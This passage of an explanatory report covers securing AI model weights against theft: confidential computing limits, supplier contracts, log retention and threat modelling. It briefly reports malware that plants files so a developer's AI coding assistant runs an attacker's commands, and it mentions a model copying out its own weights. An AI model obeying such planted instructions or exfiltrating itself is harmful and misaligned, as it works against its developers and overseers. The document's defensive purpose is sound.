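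RAND also noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed areas by recording the traffic between processor and memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so a developer that uses confidential computing still has to trust whoever runs the data centre or guard the machines itself.

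Engineers also lose some of their usual debugging tools, since they can't inspect a sealed system's memory. To test the control, a team can give outside specialists an administrator's account and see whether they can recover any weights.

### What to require of suppliers

A customer that sends weights to a hosting company relies on that company's keys, staff and logs. According to Fireworks AI's *Data security*, the company encrypts stored models and adapters, but doesn't let customers encrypt files before upload or manage the storage keys. This encryption protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but not if an intruder uses a login the system accepts. According to TechRadar, Uber's letter to affected drivers says someone used a supplier employee's login to take its data.

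If customers held the keys, they could make stored copies unreadable as soon as they heard of an intrusion. The weights would still be exposed while the model was running, because the host needs them decrypted to run it. Confidential computing can reduce this exposure.

Security certificates are a useful minimum. Fireworks AI's *data security* lists a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. It also says that vendors undergo rigorous due diligence. Neither Fireworks document is dated, so they may not describe its security in October 2026. An audit also can't rule out future intrusions. A customer that checked only Fireworks would have missed the outside cloud provider through which the second intruder got in.

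Contracts should therefore require a supplier to:

- list every copy of the weights, including those held by its own suppliers;
- keep the weights on machines it doesn't share among customers;
- keep read logs for an agreed period and hand them over on request;
- report unauthorised access within a day, without waiting for proof of copying;
- let the customer's testers try to reach the files.

Wiz researchers tested three AI platforms in 2024 and concluded that containers were not a secure enough barrier between customers, TechTarget reports. The requirement for separate machines is based on that finding. Separate machines cost more, and a small customer may lack the bargaining power to demand them. Such a customer can still send the platform fewer models, delete those it no longer uses and keep its most valuable one elsewhere.

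### Logs that outlast the intrusion

Logs have to cover the whole time an intruder might have been inside. Intruders in the BRICKSTORM cases stayed for more than a year on average, and Google had to look back more than 18 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. Two years is a reasonable minimum for records of who read the weights and how much data was transferred out, though some intrusions will last longer.

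These records need little space. Logging a million file reads a day, at 500 bytes per record, adds up to 365 GB over two years. The full contents of network traffic need much more space. A connection that carries an average of 1 Gbit/s would produce nearly 8,000 TB in the same period, so it makes sense to keep summaries of traffic for years and full contents for days.

Long logs also hold a detailed record of employees' work, and managers who use it for other purposes can breach privacy law or damage trust. The developer should limit who can search the logs and record each search. An intruder may try to delete the evidence, so at SL2 RAND requires logs that nobody can edit, and at SL4 it suggests sending them to a separate network over one-way connections. Once a year, the security team can test the logs by picking a date 18 months earlier and trying to list everyone who read a particular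 weight file that day.

### Guarding against thieves nobody has caught

The main objection to choosing controls from past incidents is that the known cases involve thieves who got caught or published what they took. Controls based on those cases would protect a developer from careless employees and criminals who publicize their thefts, but not from more capable attackers who use other methods. RAND likewise warns that an analysis of detected operations would "systematically underestimate" advanced attacks. National security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

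The lack of public cases is little reassurance that states have not stolen model weights. If a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already taken a particular model, and a 5% chance that such a theft would become public, the absence of a public case should lower the first estimate only to about 19%.

Threat modelling starts from what attackers could do and works out which routes would lead them to the weights. RAND included attack vectors with no public record of use if most of the experts who commented thought them likely or several said they knew of secret cases. This can give defenders a head start. In 2024 RAND listed prompts that make an AI system run an attacker's code, a route that none of the known weight leaks would have suggested. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* reports that malware called DUSTMAKER now plants files in software projects so that a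 developer's AI coding assistant runs the attacker's commands.

Threat modelling also has weaknesses. Experts can always imagine another attack, outsiders can't check claims about secret operations, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. A team focused on signals leaking from its hardware might overlook the risk that a customer's employee will leak a licensed copy of the model. Even RAND's long list of attack routes is incomplete, because it has no separate entry for a model that copies out its own weights.

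Incident data can show which routes attackers have already used successfully, and so which ones need closing. Threat modelling adds the routes that capable attackers would probably try. Red-team tests, in which specialists attack the developer's own systems with permission, show whether the defences work on those systems. Some controls also protect against methods that nobody has thought of. A limit on outgoing data applies to anyone taking weights out over the network, whether a spy, a criminal or an AI agent, and deleting an unnecessary copy means that it can't be stolen by any method.

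When these sources conflict, a successful test should settle whether a route is open. If testers copy a dummy model through a supplier's account, that route is open, even if no incident database contains such a case or the threat model rated it unlikely. A failed test is weaker evidence that a route is closed, because testers have limited time and can't legally threaten an employee's family or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part.

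If the incident record and the threat model disagree and no test can settle the question, the choice of controls should depend on what the developer would lose. A leading developer should follow the threat model when protecting its most capable model, because nobody can recover stolen weights and a theft by a state would probably not appear in the incident record. A hospital with a customised open model should usually follow the incident record and spend its money on securing credentials, suppliers and exposed storage. It has less that a state would want, and extortionists have already stolen a healthcare organisation's model.

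A team whose threat model now focuses on states should keep its controls against attack routes that have worked before, such as stolen passwords, because states can use those routes too.
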